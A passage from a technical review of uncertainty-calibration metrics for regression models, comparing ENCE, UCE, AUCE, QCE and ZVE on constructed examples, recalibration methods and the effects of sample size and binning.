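It has a side effect, however. When a model is underconfident, RMSE lies between 0 and RMV, so the normalized gap can't exceed 1. When a model is overconfident, RMSE can be any multiple of RMV and the gap has no upper limit. Walker and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in the average of z², and propose a measure without it. For a single output, their measure divides the gap between mean squared error and mean variance by the sum of the two:

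NGUCE = Σ (nⱼ/n) |MSE(j) − MV(j)| / (MSE(j) + MV(j))

Here MSE(j) and MV(j) are the mean squared error and mean predicted variance in bin j, and nⱼ/n is the fraction of predictions in that bin. The table gives the scores, ignoring sampling noise, for a model whose errors are unbiased and Gaussian and whose predicted σ is wrong by the same factor everywhere.

| Stated σ relative to the true value | ENCE | NGUCE | AUCE |
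|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9.00 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Half | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 times | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 times | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Twice | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Ten times | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The asymmetry hardly matters when miscalibration is small, but it can mislead someone who tunes a model by its ENCE. Suppose the errors have a true standard deviation of 2 throughout, and the model assigns σ = 1 to half the predictions and σ = 4 to the rest. The normalized gaps are 1 and 0.5, so ENCE is 0.75, although the pooled AUCE is only about 0.05. Doubling every σ halves ENCE to 0.375, while halving every σ raises it to 1.5. No single multiplier gives a lower ENCE than doubling, yet doubling leaves half the predictions with a σ four times too large.

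### UCE: the gap in squared units

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, apply Levi's definition to the total of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their score, the uncertainty calibration error (UCE), compares variances directly and does not normalize the gap:

UCE = Σ (nⱼ/n) |MSE(j) − MV(j)|

They use bins of equal width in σ², which can contain very different numbers of predictions, and weight each bin by its share of the data.

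*Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Denoising with Bayesian Deep Image Prior* (2020) explains that if a model assigns an uncertainty of, for example, 0.2 to a set of pixels, their mean squared error should also be 0.2. It also describes well-calibrated uncertainty as correlating linearly with the error, but this requirement is too weak, because halving every correct variance would leave its correlation with the squared error unchanged.

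For the ten predictions, UCE is 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 9.11, or 4.67. The bin with σ = 2 contributes 98% of this, compared with 87% of ENCE. If the two groups swapped z-scores, UCE would fall to 1.58, while ENCE would stay the same. UCE may suit a user who gives more weight to errors that are larger in absolute terms. But *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* cautions that UCE can be skewed towards bins with high uncertainty and is more sensitive to outliers.

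UCE also depends on the units. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies UCE by 3.24, the square of 1.8. Laves and colleagues rescale every outcome to lie between 0 and 1, which lets them report UCE as a percentage.

They also average the squared errors of the many MC-Dropout runs for each input, whereas most other researchers take the squared error of the mean prediction. This adds the variance between runs to the measured error. For the five temperature predictions of 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 °C, it would add 0.4 to an expected squared error of 4. A calibrated model would therefore look slightly overconfident, and Laves and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation can introduce some bias.

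### z-scores within bins

Another approach is to compute z-scores first and then bin them. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* proposes calculating the variance of the z-scores in each bin, with a confidence interval, and checking whether the variance is compatible with 1. The z-scores can be binned by σ or by another quantity, such as the predicted value. The variance leaves out any bias shared by a whole bin, so Pernot later replaced it with the mean of z².

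The mean of z² is 0.78 for the five predictions with σ = 1 and 3.28 for the five with σ = 2. The square root of each mean is the factor by which σ should be multiplied. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* plots the inverse of this root, using the variance of z instead of the mean of z², because the inverse is easier to read. Here the inverse is 1.13 for the first bin, so σ is 13% too large, and 0.55 for the second, so σ is 55% of the size it should be.

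When all the predictions in a bin have the same σ, this method and the comparison of RMSE with RMV give the same information. They can differ when σ varies within the bin. Suppose half the predictions have σ = 1 and half have σ = 3, but the typical error is 3 in the first half and 1 in the second. The mean squared error and the mean variance are both 5, so the normalized gap is 0. Each z-score divides an error by its own σ, so the mean of z² is (9 + 1/9)/2, or about 4.6.

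Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, prefers z-scores for this reason and combines the bins into a single number, the z-variance error:

ZVE = exp[(1/N) Σ |ln vⱼ|]

Here vⱼ is the variance of the z-scores in bin j. A perfect score is 1. Because of the logarithm, variances of 4 and ¼ get the same score, so ZVE does not share the asymmetry of ENCE. The ten predictions have a ZVE of about 2.0, so the variance of the z-scores in a bin is typically too large or too small by a factor of about two.

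### QCE: coverage within bins of σ

All of these measures test only the size of the errors, so they can miss a distribution with the wrong shape. The quantile calibration error (QCE) of Küppers and colleagues combines the two approaches by measuring coverage separately in each bin of σ:

QCE(p) = Σ (nⱼ/n) |Cⱼ(p) − p|

Cⱼ(p) is the fraction of outcomes in bin j that fall inside their intervals at level p. At the 90% level, the intervals contain all five outcomes with σ = 1 and two of the five with σ = 2. The gaps from 0.9 are 0.1 and 0.5, so QCE is 0.3. The calibration curve has a gap of only 0.2 at this level, because the excess coverage in one bin offsets part of the shortfall in the other.

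Küppers and colleagues average QCE over 19 levels from 5% to 95%. They designed it for models that predict several quantities at once, such as the position, width and height of an object, and it can account for correlations between them. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) also defines a version without bins, called the marginal QCE. For a single output, the marginal QCE equals the gap between the symmetric calibration curve and the diagonal.

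Finer detail requires enough outcomes in each bin to estimate coverage at every level. QCE also ignores how far an outcome lies outside its interval. Increasing prediction 10's error from 5.8 to 58 would leave QCE unchanged at all 19 levels but raise ENCE from 0.46 to about 6.

Küppers and colleagues computed QCE, ENCE and UCE before and after recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's uncertainties using held-out data. They compared several methods, including isotonic regression, which reshapes the distributions so that pooled coverage is right, and variance scaling, which multiplies every σ by one constant. These are the results for one object detector on one data set:

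| | QCE | ENCE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 0.040 | 0.454 | 19.7 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.017 | 0.303 | 39.2 |
| Variance scaling | 0.061 | 0.175 | 3.4 |

Isotonic regression had the best QCE. Variance scaling had the worst QCE but the best ENCE and UCE. The errors had heavier tails than a Gaussian, which helps explain this result, because with such errors a σ that matches the variance generally gives Gaussian intervals the wrong coverage.

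Isotonic regression also lowered ENCE by a third but doubled UCE, even though both scores compare squared errors with variances. This is probably because the two scores weight bins differently. An improvement in most bins lowers ENCE, but in UCE a larger mismatch in a few bins with very high variance can outweigh that improvement.

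## Forecasts that pass one check and fail the other

For the object detector in the last table, isotonic regression gave the best coverage and variance scaling gave the best ENCE. In a real data set, noise or the choice of bins could cause such a disagreement. Constructed forecasts rule out both causes, because the true error distribution is known and the scores can be calculated exactly. The calculations below assume unlimited data and equal-sized bins, each with a single value of σ.

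### An uninformative σ

Suppose every error comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a coin toss sets the model's σ to either 0.5 or 2, so σ contains no information about the errors. Half the uncertainties are then half the right size, and the rest are twice the right size. As in the earlier examples, these miscalibrations partly cancel in AUCE and MCE, which are only about 0.05 and 0.11, but ENCE is 0.75. Pooled coverage at the 90% level is 79%.

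The small remaining AUCE comes from the shape of the pooled z-scores, which mix a narrow and a wide Gaussian and so have a sharper peak and heavier tails than a single Gaussian. If the model gave each forecast the shape of the pooled z-score distribution instead of a Gaussian shape, scaled by that forecast's σ, coverage would be exact at every level, and AUCE and MCE would both be 0.

The individual 90% intervals are still wrong, although on average they contain exactly 90% of the outcomes. Each interval now extends 2.56σ on either side of the mean instead of 1.64σ. With σ = 0.5 it extends 1.28 and contains 80% of the outcomes. With σ = 2 it extends 5.13 and contains practically all of them.

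ENCE still detects the problem. The pooled z-scores have a variance of (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125 and a standard deviation of 1.46, so the standard deviations of the new forecasts are 0.73 and 2.92. Since RMSE is 1 in both bins, the normalized gaps are 0.37 and 0.66, and ENCE is 0.51.

Levi and colleagues give an example that uses familiar distributions. The outcome y comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The model draws a number w from the same Gaussian, independently of y, and outputs a Cauchy distribution centred at 0 with scale γ = |w|. A Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped, but its tails are so heavy that it has no variance. Coverage is exact for the following reasons:

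1. The model's cumulative probability at the outcome is u = F(y/γ), where F is the cumulative distribution of a Cauchy with scale 1.
2. Since y is equally likely to be positive or negative, y/|w| has the same distribution as y/w.
3. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussian variables follows a Cauchy distribution with scale 1.
4. So y/γ follows the distribution F, and u is uniform between 0 and 1.

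The 50% level is easy to verify. The central 50% interval of a Cauchy distribution runs from −γ to γ, so it contains the outcome whenever |y| is smaller than |w|. This happens exactly half the time because |y| and |w| come from the same distribution.

Both the one-sided and the symmetric calibration curves therefore lie on the diagonal, although the width of each forecast is random. ENCE is undefined here because the forecasts have no finite variance, but Levi and colleagues point out that the argument doesn't depend on this property. A 1977 result by Thorin implies that some distribution exists for which the product of two independent draws is Gaussian. If the outcome y is one such draw and 1/σ is the absolute value of another, y/σ is standard Gaussian. Gaussian forecasts with a random σ then have exact coverage, although the outcomes are not Gaussian.

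Yang and Yee (2023) give the same reason for reporting ENCE alongside AUCE in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) analyse a similar, much older problem from forecasting in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. In their example, based on one by Hamill (2001), a chief forecaster assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. The true distribution is Gaussian with variance 1. One student's mean is always 0.5 too high and another's is always 0.5 too low, but both state the correct variance. The third has the right mean but states a variance of 1.69.

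In a simulation of 10,000 forecasts, the histogram of u values was essentially flat. Gneiting and colleagues show that one-sided coverage is never more than 0.0032 from the stated level. But the errors are largest where σ is smallest. When σ = 1, the mean squared error is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so RMSE is 1.12, while when σ = 1.3, RMSE is 1. ENCE is 0.16, and the points on the error-based plot slope downwards. All of these forecasts are Gaussian, so a nearly perfect calibration curve doesn't require an unusual distribution.

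### The right variance with the wrong shape

Forecasts that pass the error-based check but fail the confidence-based one are even easier to construct. Suppose every error is either +σ or −σ, with equal probability. If the forecast is 20 °C with σ = 2 °C, the temperature is always 18 or 22 °C. Every squared error equals σ², so RMSE equals RMV in any bin and ENCE is 0.

If the forecasts are Gaussian, their coverage is very poor. An interval contains the outcome only if it extends at least σ from the mean, which happens at about the 68.3% level. Below that level the intervals contain no outcomes, and above it they contain all of them. MCE is therefore 0.68, and

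AUCE = ∫₀^0.683 p dp + ∫_0.683^1 (1 − p) dp = 0.233 + 0.050 = 0.28

For comparison, a Gaussian model with Gaussian errors would have the same AUCE if its σ were about 35% of the true value.

Errors that always equal ±σ are artificial, but the same problem occurs with more realistic ones. The Laplace errors discussed earlier, with a variance of σ², also give an ENCE of 0. Their MCE is 0.12, at about the 38% level, and their AUCE is 0.07. A Gaussian model whose σ is 20% too small has nearly the same MCE and AUCE. An analyst who sees only an AUCE of 0.07 can't tell whether to increase σ or leave it alone, but ENCE is 0.25 for the Gaussian model and 0 for the Laplace errors.

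Matching more features of the errors doesn't always ensure correct coverage. In *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, Gneiting and Resin (2021) call a forecast moment calibrated if, across the cases where it states a given value for the mean, mean square, mean cube or any higher moment, the outcomes have that value for that moment. They note that such a forecast can still have incorrect coverage, because different distributions can share all their moments.

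Object detectors provide a real example. Küppers and colleagues found that the errors of one detector fitted a Cauchy distribution much better than a Gaussian. They tested four combinations of detector and data set, and before recalibration the one with the lowest ENCE (0.096) also had the highest QCE (0.154). Isotonic regression reduced its QCE to 0.020 but raised its ENCE to 0.121. The original uncertainties were therefore better for a tracking algorithm that uses only the variance, but much worse for drawing intervals around an object.

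### A bias that σ conceals

Both checks can also miss an error in the mean. Suppose the model always predicts σ = 1, and the outcomes are on average 0.6 higher than the predicted mean, with a standard deviation of 0.8 around that average. The mean squared error is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so ENCE is 0.

The symmetric calibration curve stays very close to the diagonal. If the errors are Gaussian, the 50% intervals contain 48% of the outcomes and the 90% intervals contain 90%. AUCE is 0.01 and MCE is 0.02. In a test set of ordinary size, these gaps would be hard to distinguish from noise.

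Yet 77% of the outcomes lie above the model's median. The one-sided curve shows this, with coverage of 0.23 at the 50% level, a largest gap of 0.27 and an area of 0.18. The model that always predicts too low, from the earlier discussion of one-sided intervals, is an extreme case, and its ENCE is also 0.

The bias makes the intervals wider than necessary. If the modeller added 0.6 to every prediction, σ could fall to 0.8 and all the intervals would be a fifth narrower. Pernot's test of the average z-score would also reveal the bias, because the average is 0.6 instead of 0. It would not detect the two biased students in Hamill's example, because their errors cancel.

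### Isotonic recalibration

The uninformative forecasts with exact coverage might seem contrived, but a standard recalibration method produces forecasts of this kind whenever σ is uninformative. Kuleshov and colleagues introduced it together with their definition of calibration. It relabels the model's probabilities in these steps:

1. Take a recalibration set, preferably one that the model was not trained on.
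2. For each case, compute u = F(y), the probability integral transform of the outcome.
3. For each u, compute the fraction of all cases in the set whose u values are no higher.
4. Fit a function R that never decreases and maps each u to that fraction. This is the isotonic regression.
5. Replace each new forecast F(y) with R(F(y)).

For example, if only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95% points, R maps 0.95 to 0.80, so the model's original 95% point becomes its 80% point.

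In the ten-prediction data set, the second-highest z-score is 1.7, which gives u = 0.96. Nine of the ten u values are no higher than this, so R maps 0.96 to 0.9. After recalibration, the 90% point is at μ + 1.7σ instead of μ + 1.28σ. R maps the other nine values the same way, so the recalibrated u values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.

Levi and colleagues explain that recalibration by isotonic regression always fits the recalibration set perfectly, even if σ is statistically independent of the errors. The standard algorithm, which Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019) describe in *Distribution Calibration for Regression*, repeatedly averages neighbouring values that are out of order until the result never decreases. Here it has nothing to average, because a cumulative fraction can't decrease as u increases. Shuffling the σ values in the ten-prediction data set would change the z-scores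 and the function R, but the recalibrated u values would again be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. On new data from the same source, coverage is right apart from sampling error.

For Gaussian forecasts, it is easy to see what the method does to σ. Since F(y) = Φ(z), the recalibrated forecast is

R(Φ(z)) = G(z)

where G is the cumulative distribution of the pooled z-scores. Every forecast gets the same new shape, stretched by its own σ. This is exactly the change that gave the coin-tossing model perfect coverage. The new standard deviation is σ multiplied by the standard deviation of the z-scores, so all the uncertainties change by the same factor. If one prediction had twice the uncertainty of another before recalibration, it still does afterwards.

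The method can therefore correct a wrong shape or a bias proportional to σ, but it can't make an uninformative σ informative. When the errors are ±σ, it would correctly replace each Gaussian with a forecast of two equally likely values. It would also correct the biased model by moving each mean up by 0.6 and reducing σ to 0.8. The coin-tossing model would keep its random σ.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested their recalibration method on eight public data sets with 194 to 8,192 examples, using their sum of squared gaps as the score. For a Bayesian neural network, recalibration improved the score on all eight, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For Bayesian linear regression, it improved the score on six and made it slightly worse on two. These results show that the corrected coverage carries over to new data, but they provide little evidence about whether σ was informative, since with enough data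 the score would also improve for a random σ.

Kuleshov and colleagues also measure sharpness, the average variance of the forecasts, which should be as small as possible. They do not claim that calibration alone makes a forecast useful. The coin-tossing model does poorly on sharpness. After isotonic recalibration its average variance is 4.5, whereas a model that always stated σ = 1 would have the same perfect coverage with a variance of 1. But an analyst with only one model can't make this comparison, and an average variance of 4.5 doesn't look wrong by itself.

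Song and colleagues address the limitation by letting the recalibration function depend on the prediction. Most combinations of μ and σ occur only once, so their method also uses outcomes from predictions with similar values to fit a three-parameter function. For the coin-tossing model, such a method could in principle learn to widen the forecasts with σ = 0.5 and narrow those with σ = 2.

### Scaling σ by one factor

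Levi and colleagues propose a simpler method, the variance scaling from the previous section, which keeps the Gaussian shape. They choose the factor s that gives the lowest NLL on the recalibration set. Laves and colleagues write the quantity to minimise, for m cases, as

m ln s + (1/(2s²)) Σ z²

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the solution directly:

s² = average of z²

Scaling therefore enforces the weakest condition from the first section, that z² should average 1. It requires no numerical search, although Yang and Yee try a list of candidate factors and Levi and colleagues use gradient descent. The formula printed by Levi and colleagues has a minus sign before the second term, so minimising it as written would shrink s towards zero.

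For the ten predictions, s is the square root of 2.03, or 1.42. Scaling lowers ENCE from 0.46 to 0.33. The normalized gap falls from 0.81 to 0.27 at σ = 2, where the errors were much larger than predicted, but rises from 0.12 to 0.38 at σ = 1, where the uncertainties were nearly right.

For the coin-tossing model, s is 1.46. This is the same factor by which isotonic regression changes σ, because the errors have a mean of zero. The two methods therefore give the same ENCE but very different coverage:

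| Coin-tossing model | AUCE | MCE | ENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| σ scaling | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

Scaling makes the pooled coverage worse. The original AUCE was low because intervals that were too narrow offset those that were too wide, and enlarging all of them upsets this balance. An analyst using only AUCE would reject the scaling, while one using only ENCE would see no difference between the two methods.

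Scaling has no effect on the errors of ±σ or on the biased model, since z² already averages 1 in both. Its main advantage is that it requires estimating only one number. Laves and colleagues compared it with a more flexible method in the style of Kuleshov's, a small neural network with 16 hidden units, on four medical imaging tasks. In the task with the smallest recalibration set, 600 images of breast tissue, the UCE of one network rose from 0.11% to 0.36% with the flexible method and to 0.15% with scaling. They suggest that the flexible method overfitted the recalibration set. In a task with 2,000 recalibration images, estimating age from scans of the hand, the flexible method did better than scaling for two of three networks and equally well for the third.

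### Random and trained uncertainties

Levi and colleagues tested their criticism on artificial data. They drew 50,000 inputs x uniformly between 0.1 and 1, and drew each outcome from a Gaussian with mean x and standard deviation x. They trained a four-layer network to predict the outcome. They assigned each prediction a random σ between 1 and 10 instead of training the network to predict σ, and then recalibrated on 6,000 separate cases.

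After isotonic recalibration, the calibration curve was almost exactly on the diagonal, although a plot of the predicted against the true standard deviation showed no relationship. The error-based plot was far from its diagonal. This is expected from the calculation for the coin-tossing model. If the network had learned the mean perfectly, RMSE would be about 0.61 at every σ. With many bins, ENCE would be about 0.84 before recalibration and about 0.52 after either kind.

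They then trained the network to predict σ, and it learned the true standard deviations almost perfectly. Neither recalibration method changed the results much. The calibration curves for the trained and the random σ looked almost the same after isotonic recalibration, but the error-based plots were easy to tell apart.

In the second experiment, an object detector predicted the horizontal position, vertical position, width and height of objects in real images, with a separate σ for each of the four values. Levi and colleagues trained the detector on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They then trained only the part that predicts σ, keeping the rest of the network frozen. They recalibrated on about 6,000 street scenes from the KITTI driving data set and tested on about 1,500 more, which contained 37,000 objects.

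| Output | ENCE before | After σ scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

This is the detector from the previous section whose points rose steadily above the diagonal. The scaling factors were between 1.1 and 1.2. Isotonic regression gave the lower ENCE for the two positions, and scaling did for the width and height. Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the isotonic method "still shows good results", even though they consider the definition behind it flawed.

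This is partly because, with Gaussian forecasts, isotonic regression should multiply every σ by one factor, just as scaling does. The paper's table supports this, because the coefficient of variation of σ (its standard deviation divided by its mean) is the same before recalibration and after either method. Multiplying by a common factor works well when σ is informative but too small throughout, as it was here. The differences in ENCE probably come from how each method estimates that factor.

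When the researchers left the σ part of the detector untrained, with random weights, isotonic recalibration again produced an almost perfect calibration curve, but the error-based check again showed severe miscalibration. A straight curve after isotonic recalibration therefore doesn't show that σ is informative, but this is no reason to avoid the method when the uncertainties are already informative. The evidence on real data comes from one detector, and Levi and colleagues say that other tasks may require more complex recalibration.

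### When both checks are passed

A model with Gaussian forecasts passes both checks under the condition from the previous section, that among predictions with the same σ the errors are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ²:

(y − μ) given σ ~ N(0, σ²) for every value of σ

Each constructed case violates a different part of this condition. The coin-tossing model's errors have the wrong variance at each σ, the errors of ±σ have a distribution with the wrong shape, and the biased model's errors have the wrong mean.

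Auto-calibration, the strongest definition from the first section, also guarantees that a model passes both checks, for forecasts of any shape with a finite variance. Song and colleagues prove this for coverage. If the outcomes follow the stated distribution in every group of identical forecasts, a fraction p of each group falls below its p-point, so a fraction p of the whole data set does too. The same reasoning applies to the squared errors.

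The errors have to be measured from each forecast's own mean. Gneiting and Resin show why with the example of a perfect forecaster, who always states the correct mean and the correct variance, which is 1. If the means themselves vary with a variance of 1, the outcomes have a total variance of 2, and comparing that with the stated variance of 1 would make the forecaster look overconfident.

The condition on the errors is sufficient but not necessary for passing both checks. Suppose half the predictions have σ = 1 and half have σ = 2. The absolute z-scores are all between 0.51 and 1.59 at σ = 1, and all outside that range at σ = 2. Each group's z-scores follow a standard Gaussian restricted to its range, with positive and negative errors equally likely. These limits give each group half of the Gaussian's probability and an average z² of 1.

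The z-scores from the two groups together follow a standard Gaussian exactly, so AUCE, MCE and ENCE are all 0. But the 50% intervals contain 22% of the outcomes at σ = 1 and 78% at σ = 2, and the 90% intervals contain 100% and 80%, respectively. QCE, which measures coverage within each group, would be 0.28 at the 50% level.

| Forecast | AUCE | MCE | One-sided area | ENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ of 0.5 or 2 at random, Gaussian shape | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
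| The same σ, shape of the pooled z-scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Cauchy forecasts with random scale | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Hamill's three students | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Errors of exactly ±σ | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Laplace errors with variance σ² | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Errors with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8, σ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Different error shapes at σ = 1 and σ = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

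## How sample size, binning and outliers change the scores

The zeros in the last table assume unlimited data. On a real test set, even a perfectly calibrated model has an AUCE, MCE and ENCE above zero, because chance makes the coverage at each level and the RMSE in each bin slightly too high or too low. All three scores ignore the sign of these gaps, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel out.

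### The floor under ENCE

The ENCE that a calibrated model can expect on finite data is easy to derive for Gaussian errors. Suppose a bin contains n predictions, all with the same correct σ:

1. Each z² has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the average of z² over the bin has a standard deviation of √(2/n).
2. RMSE/RMV is the square root of this average. Taking the square root of a number close to 1 roughly halves its distance from 1, so the ratio has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2n).
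3. The average absolute deviation of a Gaussian quantity is √(2/π) times its standard deviation.

Combining the last two steps gives the expected gap:

√(2/π) × 1/√(2n) = 1/√(πn)

ENCE is the average of these gaps, so it has the same expected value. If M predictions are split into N equal bins, each bin holds n = M/N predictions and the floor is about 0.56 × √(N/M). *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (Pernot, 2024) found the same factor of 0.56 by simulating calibrated data sets with 2,000 to 16,000 predictions and 10 to 50 bins. The distribution of σ had little effect on this factor.

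The table gives the expected ENCE on 5,000 predictions for a calibrated model and for two models whose σ is too large throughout.

| Bins | Predictions per bin | σ correct | σ 5% too large | σ 25% too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 20% |
| 50 | 100 | 5.6% | 6.8% | 20% |
| 100 | 50 | 8.0% | 8.7% | 20% |
| Any number, unlimited data | – | 0 | 4.8% | 20% |

A calibrated model would therefore get an ENCE of 8% with 100 bins, but the same score with 10 bins indicates miscalibration. The calibrated model's score varies between test sets of this size with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, whatever the number of bins. The model whose σ is 5% too large scores about four standard deviations above the calibrated model's average with 10 bins, but only about one above it with 100.

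Pernot described this pattern in 2023, in the paper that introduced ZVE. In simulations with 5,000 predictions, the ENCE of a calibrated model grew in proportion to the square root of the number of bins, reaching about 5% with 36 bins, while the ENCE of a clearly miscalibrated model hardly changed. This is because the average absolute gap reflects the common error when every bin errs in the same direction, but only random scatter when the bins' errors are spread around zero.

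### How many bins to use

Fewer bins reduce the noise, but they also merge predictions that may be miscalibrated in opposite directions. According to Pernot, some researchers use 10 to 15 bins and others far more, while an argument from histogram theory supports using the square root of the sample size, or about 71 bins for 5,000 predictions.

Theoretical work on classification favours fewer bins. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an upper limit on the total bias from merging and noise, and finds that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size. For 5,000 predictions the cube root is about 17, but the result gives only the rate of growth, not the number of bins to use. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for a squared version of the classification score, that the bias becomes negligible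 only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample. The formula for the ENCE floor implies the same, since N/M has to shrink towards zero for the floor to become negligible.

Statisticians can also subtract an estimate of the bias. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes such corrections and warns that tests based on the uncorrected score reject well-calibrated classifiers too often. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) presents a corrected estimator for the squared error. Correcting ENCE would be harder, because its floor depends on the shape of the error distribution. The first step of the derivation uses a variance of 2 for z², which holds only for Gaussian errors. Heavy tails raise the floor, and if every error is ±σ, z² is constant and the floor is zero.

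### Extrapolating to zero bins

Pernot proposes an estimate that does not depend on the choice of bins. The analyst computes ENCE for several numbers of bins, N, plots it against √N, fits a straight line and reads off the intercept at N = 0. For a calibrated model, the line should pass through the origin, so a confidence interval for the intercept that excludes zero indicates miscalibration.

The developers of the atomization-energy model from the first section reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins and considered it low. With this method, Pernot obtained an intercept of 1.9%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the real miscalibration was even smaller but probably not zero. For random-forest predictions on two materials data sets, the intercepts after recalibration were 6% and 7%, though one of them came from a line fitted to only six points.

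The intercept works better as a test than as a measurement. For the model whose σ is 5% too large, a line through the values for 50 and 100 bins in the table above would have an intercept of about 2%, less than half the true value of 4.8%. The curve flattens at small N, and a line fitted to the rising part misses this. The points also come from the same predictions, so they are not independent, and an ordinary regression will probably give too narrow an interval for the intercept.

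### Sampling error of the calibration curve

The calibration curve has no bins, but it does have sampling error. If the model is calibrated, each of the M outcomes falls inside its interval at level p with probability p. The number inside then follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the coverage is

√(p(1 − p)/M)

With 1,000 predictions, the standard error of the observed coverage is 1.6 percentage points at the 50% level and 0.9 at the 90% level. In the ten-prediction data set, it is 9.5 percentage points at the 90% level. The observed coverage of 0.7 is about two standard errors too low, and a calibrated model would have coverage of 0.7 or lower about 7% of the time.

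*The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* tests individual points on the calibration curve by putting a 95% interval around the observed coverage and checking whether the interval contains the stated level. It tests only the 50%, 75% and 95% levels, on the grounds that narrower prediction intervals have little practical interest. It tests the whole curve by comparing the miscalibration area with an upper limit.

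Neighbouring points on the curve are strongly correlated, because any outcome inside a 50% interval is also inside the 51% interval. The correlation between the coverages at levels p < q is √(p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))), which is 0.98 for 50% and 51% and 0.33 for 50% and 90%. One chance deviation can therefore shift a long stretch of the curve to one side of the diagonal, which makes such a stretch weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks.

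For a calibrated model and a large test set of M points, the gap between the curve and the diagonal behaves like a Brownian bridge divided by √M. A Brownian bridge is a random path that starts and ends at zero. *Brownian excursion area, Wright's constants in graph enumeration, and other Brownian areas* (2007) gives the average area between such a path and zero as ¼√(π/2), or about 0.313. The AUCE of a calibrated model therefore averages about 0.31/√M, with a standard deviation of 0.14/√M. The largest gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of the distance between an observed and a theoretical distribution. It averages about 0.87/√M, with a standard deviation of 0.26/√M.

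The next table shows what a perfectly calibrated Gaussian model can expect, give or take one standard deviation.

| Test predictions | AUCE | MCE | ENCE with 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.031 ± 0.014 | 0.086 ± 0.026 | 18% ± 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.010 ± 0.004 | 0.027 ± 0.008 | 5.6% ± 1.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.004 ± 0.002 | 0.012 ± 0.004 | 2.5% ± 0.6% |

MCE is noisier than AUCE because it uses only the level with the largest deviation, where chance has the most effect, while AUCE averages over all levels. When every σ is wrong by the same modest factor, MCE is about 1.5 times AUCE. But MCE's floor is 2.8 times AUCE's and its standard deviation is almost twice as large, so detecting the same fault with MCE takes more data.

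The one-sided curve has the same noise floor as the symmetric one. But when errors are equally likely in either direction, miscalibration produces only half as much area on the one-sided curve, so the analyst needs about four times as many predictions to detect it.

For ten predictions, the floors are about 0.10 for AUCE and 0.26 for MCE, so the earlier example's scores of 0.11 and 0.23 are about what a perfectly calibrated model would get. The example's ENCE with two bins was 0.46, compared with a floor of about 0.25. The strongest evidence that the model is miscalibrated is still its unusually high average z², which reflects how far outside its interval each outcome fell.

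### Extreme errors and sparse bins

The error-based check is sensitive because it uses the size of each miss, but this also makes it unstable when a few errors are extreme. Suppose a bin holds 100 predictions with σ = 1 and a mean squared error of 1. Replacing one typical error with an error of 10 raises the mean squared error to 1.99 and the RMSE to 1.41, so the normalized gap goes from 0 to 0.41. But coverage at any confidence level changes by at most one percentage point.

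Small samples and outliers affect the bins with the highest σ most. Large uncertainties are usually rare, so if the bins have equal width, those at high σ may contain only a handful of predictions. With five predictions, the expected gap is 25% even for a calibrated model, and ENCE gives that bin the same weight as one with thousands. Bins with equal numbers of predictions avoid this problem, but the last one may span a very wide range of σ. In the atomization-energy data, a few extreme errors at high σ produced a large gap in a single bin and raised ENCE when there were fewer than about 20 bins. Pernot found that ZVE was much less sensitive to these errors.

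Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, studied the problem with simulated, calibrated data sets of 5,000 predictions each. One test compared RMSE with RMV over the whole data set, and another checked whether the average of z² was 1. Both used 95% bootstrap intervals, which are found by recomputing a statistic on many new data sets drawn with replacement from the original. Because the simulated data sets were calibrated, each test should have accepted about 95% of them.

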